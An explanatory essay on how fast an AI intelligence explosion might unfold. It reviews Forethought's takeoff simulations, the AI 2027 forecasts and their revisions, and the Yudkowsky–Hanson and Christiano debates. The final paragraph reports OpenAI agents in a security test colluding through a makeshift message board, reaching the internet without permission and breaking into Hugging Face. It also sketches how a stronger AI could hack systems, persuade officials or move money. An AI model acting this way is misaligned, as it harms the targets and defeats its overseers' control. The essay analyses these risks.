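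The table applies this rule to illustrative round numbers and is a new calculation, not one of Forethought's results. In this example, software doubled every three months before AI research was fully automated, and automation makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The exponent p is 0.5, and r is constant.

| r | 3 OOMs (10 doublings) | 10 OOMs (33 doublings) | 16 OOMs (53 doublings) |
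|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 85 days | 153 days | 166 days |
| 1.25, with at least five days per doubling | 85 days | 200 days | 300 days |
| 1 | 114 days | 377 days | 605 days |
| 0.8 | 174 days | 5.7 years | 34 years |

At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. The 33rd takes about 30 hours and the 53rd less than eight, so the last million-fold gain adds only 13 days. Even infinitely many doublings would fit into 170 days. In this row, the distance to the physical limits hardly matters, but only because software ends up doubling several times a day. A training run for a leading model now takes about three months.

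In the second row, no doubling takes less than five days, a limit that applies from the 13th doubling onwards. Each further order of magnitude then takes about 17 days, and the longer climb takes 1.5 times as long as the shorter one. The five-day minimum is arbitrary. It doesn't require a new model every five days, since a month-long cycle that brought six doublings would give the same average pace.

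At r = 1, every doubling takes 11.4 days, so raising the ceiling from 10 to 16 OOMs makes the climb take 60% longer. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, so the 33rd takes half a year and the 53rd almost three years. The higher ceiling then adds 28 years to the climb. Anyone who argues that a high ceiling would lead to a fast takeoff therefore has to show first that r stays above 1.

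In the first column, by contrast, software improves a thousandfold within six months in every row, including the one where progress is fading. For a comparatively small improvement like this, the starting pace matters more than r. Without the eightfold jump at the start, every time in the table except those in the second row would be eight times as long, and the 85 days would become almost two years. A software explosion that stopped after a single order of magnitude, as Erdil and Barnett expect, could still be over in under six weeks.

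The result also depends on what counts as a doubling. Forethought measures software by how much AI labour it provides, and counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of labour. Its ceiling of 6 to 16 OOMs refers to training efficiency, so ten OOMs would be about 66 doublings of labour instead of 33. The climb would then take 169 days instead of 153 at r = 1.25, and about a century instead of six years at r = 0.8.

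A smaller p brings the rows closer together. With Forethought's median of 0.3, the ten-OOM climb takes about 210 days at r = 1.25 and 2.7 years at r = 0.8.

### Letting the returns fall

Davidson and Houlden don't hold r constant but let it fall steadily to zero at the ceiling. They start from the day when AI replaces every human researcher at one company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. After that, the company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. The simulation then draws four numbers at random, over and over, from these ranges:

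| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress on the first day | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r on the first day | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Estimates of the initial speed-up rest partly on opinion. Five AI researchers, when asked directly, thought such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden count software as half of all AI progress, so they double this to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total was 28-fold.

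A third estimate comes from interviews for the AI 2027 project, in which researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their own progress by 40%. That implies a 21-fold speed-up from the automated workforce. A fourth estimate, from a simple economic formula, is 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all four estimates, because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation. The choice directly affects how long the climb takes, since a company that starts 32 times faster finishes the same climb in a sixteenth of the time it would need if it started twice as fast.

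A single run of the paper's formula, using the median values and a ceiling 33 doublings away, shows how falling returns slow progress. The first ten doublings take three and a half months, the next ten take five months, and the five after that take ten months. Software therefore covers three quarters of the distance to the ceiling in about a year and a half. The next five doublings take more than 12 years, and the last three take about 2,000 years.

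The 2,000-year figure isn't a credible forecast, because it depends on the assumption that r falls in a straight line. But in any model where returns disappear at the ceiling, progress will slow down before reaching it. An explosion could cover most of the orders of magnitude quickly and still take a very long time to reach the limit.

### What the simulation found

Forethought reports the results as years of ordinary AI progress that fit into a shorter period.

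| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Ordinary progress comes from growth in computing power as well as better software, so three years of it here means six years' worth of software improvements. Three years of ordinary progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and amounts to roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

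The first result needs little feedback, as long as progress doesn't slow down much. At the median eightfold speed-up, a year at a constant pace already produces eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress.

Ten years of progress in one year is harder. Software has to improve 20 times faster than before, on average over the year, and the ceiling has to be at least ten years of progress away. The ceiling is closer than that in 40% of the runs, which rules the result out. Its height therefore matters a lot for an extreme explosion, though very little for a large one. Thirty years of progress in one year would take about 30 OOMs of software gains, or a new kind of AI that improves without much more effective compute.

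Davidson and Houlden say their own model starts too abruptly. An AI that speeds up research 30-fold would probably come after one that speeds it up tenfold, and the earlier system would already have used up some of the easy gains. In a second version built to correct this, AI initially adds 10% to the pace of software progress, and its contribution grows over five years. Because this version starts earlier, they also gave it a higher r (a median of 1.7) and a more distant ceiling. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays at about 60%, but the chance of ten years' progress rises to about 30%. They attribute the increase to the more aggressive inputs, so it doesn't show that a gradual start makes an explosion larger.

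Other simplifications could make the simulation too slow or too fast. Companies will probably keep buying chips, which would speed progress up, but they may also stop for safety checks, which would slow it down. The simulation includes neither a stall soon after full automation nor a radically new method, so Davidson and Houlden think it underestimates the chance of very small and very large explosions. It also sets the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers at 1. If the true value is much lower, a median speed-up of eight is far too high.

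### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

In the calculation described earlier, Chan and colleagues find that progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, provided that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. They start from today's pace and get the whole increase from the feedback loop. Forethought's forecast differs mainly because it puts most of the increase into an initial jump, which makes progress eight times faster on the first day. If Chan and colleagues also started with an eightfold jump, the next tenfold increase in their calculation would take about two months.

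The calculation needs only eight or nine doublings of software, or less than three orders of magnitude, so it would hold even if the ceiling were much lower than Forethought thinks. But it can't be extended much further as it stands, because with r constant, the curve would reach infinity less than two months after the pace reached ten times.

At ten times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. The two forecasts aren't independent, because Davidson is an author of both.

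### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, summarises the scenario, in which coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting intelligence explosion takes AI past human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028. The takeoff lasts well under a year, which would be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms.

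Forethought notes that AI 2027 relies less on estimates of r than on guesses about how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. AI 2027 then divides that time by the speed-up from AI, which it puts at 5-fold for an AI that beats the best human programmers and 417-fold for one that beats the best human AI researchers. Ten years of human work would take two years at the first speed and about nine days at the second, so the length of takeoff depends mainly on how soon the first system leads to the second. By a rough calculation, Forethought's simulation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

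The group postponed its dates at the end of 2025. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for an AI that writes software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 attributes the delay to physical constraints that the earlier model largely left out, such as shortages of electricity and chips and the slow construction of data centres.

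This revision made the climb longer as well as later, since the two dates are more than three years apart. The gap isn't a direct estimate of how long takeoff would take, because writing software is only part of AI research. The difference between two central dates also may not equal the central estimate of the time between the events.

In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The blogger thezvi quotes the group's reaction in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters now thought that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive during 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had expected it around 2030 before METR's report. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If both arrived in 2027, the second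 would follow the first within months.

The group had moved its central forecast for superintelligence from early 2028 to 2034, but now puts a large part of its probability on 2027. The biggest reason for the latest change was METR's report, which covers only one company. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates.

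Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. He concludes that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. This challenges the more basic claim that more computation produces more useful ability.

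Naam's evidence is a useful check because it comes from real work, but it doesn't contradict METR's result. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published enough detail. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, largely on benchmarks, so the models' scores could improve twice as fast while the tasks people can safely hand over to them grow slowly. If Naam is right about research tasks as well, full automation is further away than in the November forecast, though the climb after it could still be fast.

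### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Yudkowsky's range is much wider than any of these. Forethought quotes his 2013 paper as expecting an explosion that lasts "months or years, or days or seconds". He gets such short times by assuming returns far above the threshold and a very fast cycle. In the table above, the first doubling at r = 1.25 takes 11 days. A takeoff of a few days needs a much faster start, a much higher r, or a discovery that brings many doublings at once. None of the simulations with measured inputs has a takeoff that fast as its typical result, but they have to leave out the kind of discovery Yudkowsky has in mind.

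In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could improve its own system until it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson thought useful ability comes from a great many separate discoveries, most of which any single project has to get from others. Companies buy, copy and license each other's work, so a project that improves faster also makes its rivals better. On this view, AI raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single machine gets very far ahead.

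Hanson accepts that growth could speed up enormously, but he disputes that the feedback loop can run inside one company. He compares AI to the change from farming to industry, which shortened the world economy's doubling time from roughly 900 years to about 15. Another 60-fold speedup would shorten it to three months.

Evidence since then supports Yudkowsky and Hanson on different points. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems now do a growing part of those companies' research, and the companies can use them before anyone else, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a loop inside one project. But several companies have such systems, and they learn from each other's products and publications. They also all depend on chips, power and staff from the wider economy, as Hanson would expect. Whether one project could get far ahead of the others depends a good deal on how quickly they learn of its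 discoveries.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world economic output rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

World output grows by about 3% a year and doubles in roughly 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year, which almost no country has sustained for long. A "slow" takeoff in this sense could still take well under a decade to get from an ordinary economy to one that doubles every year. Binder's robot economy would count as slow, since he expects its first doubling to take several years.

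Christiano argued that slightly less capable systems would change the world before the most capable ones arrived, because companies would already be selling the weaker systems and making large profits from them. He didn't dispute that the loop accelerates or that the ceiling is high.

Christiano's timelines have since become much shorter. In his late-2026 lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicts much faster progress within a year or two and describes billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying there is a reasonable chance of such systems within a year. According to the podcast's host, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow a government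 in that time, if nobody slows development down.

World output is far from doubling in four years. By Christiano's test, the takeoff would be fast if AI of this kind arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within a year. It would be slow if output still took four years to double, even though the laboratories had finished their part in months.

### Inside the laboratory and outside it

Software can improve a great deal before the world's power supply grows much. In the table's fastest row, software becomes ten billion times more efficient in 153 days. If the power supply takes four years to double, as Binder estimates for the first doubling, it would grow by about 8% in that time.

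Chan and colleagues accept that even AI with far greater general abilities than humans might not speed up technology very much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, suppliers would have to learn to produce specialised materials, and companies would have to comply with regulations. How much these delays matter depends on how many of them better planning can remove. An AI might design an experiment that needs 10 trials instead of 1,000, but if each trial takes a month and depends on the result of the previous one, the work still takes 10 months.

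People who expect a fast takeoff also often distinguish the speed of software progress from the speed of industrial change. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that automating AI research alone is enough to start an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence would then solve robotics and make dramatic advances in other sciences "within years", and an industrial explosion would follow. This account does not claim that factories would change within weeks of a software breakthrough.

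The same gap between AI progress and economic growth already shows up on a small scale. Thezvi notes that part of Christiano's podcast deals with why revenue growth is slowing when METR reports that AI progress has doubled. Revenue is a poor measure of research speed because it depends on how many customers adopt a product and what they pay. But its slowing growth is a reasonable sign that faster progress inside a company doesn't speed up the rest of the economy by the same factor.

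AI can have some effects before anyone builds factories or finds customers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a computer security test in which each was supposed to work alone. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They needed no new hardware. A much more capable AI could break into systems, persuade officials or move money almost as quickly as its abilities grew in the laboratory, while changes in medicine and energy took years. Its developers and governments might therefore have to make their most important decisions before the physical economy had changed much.
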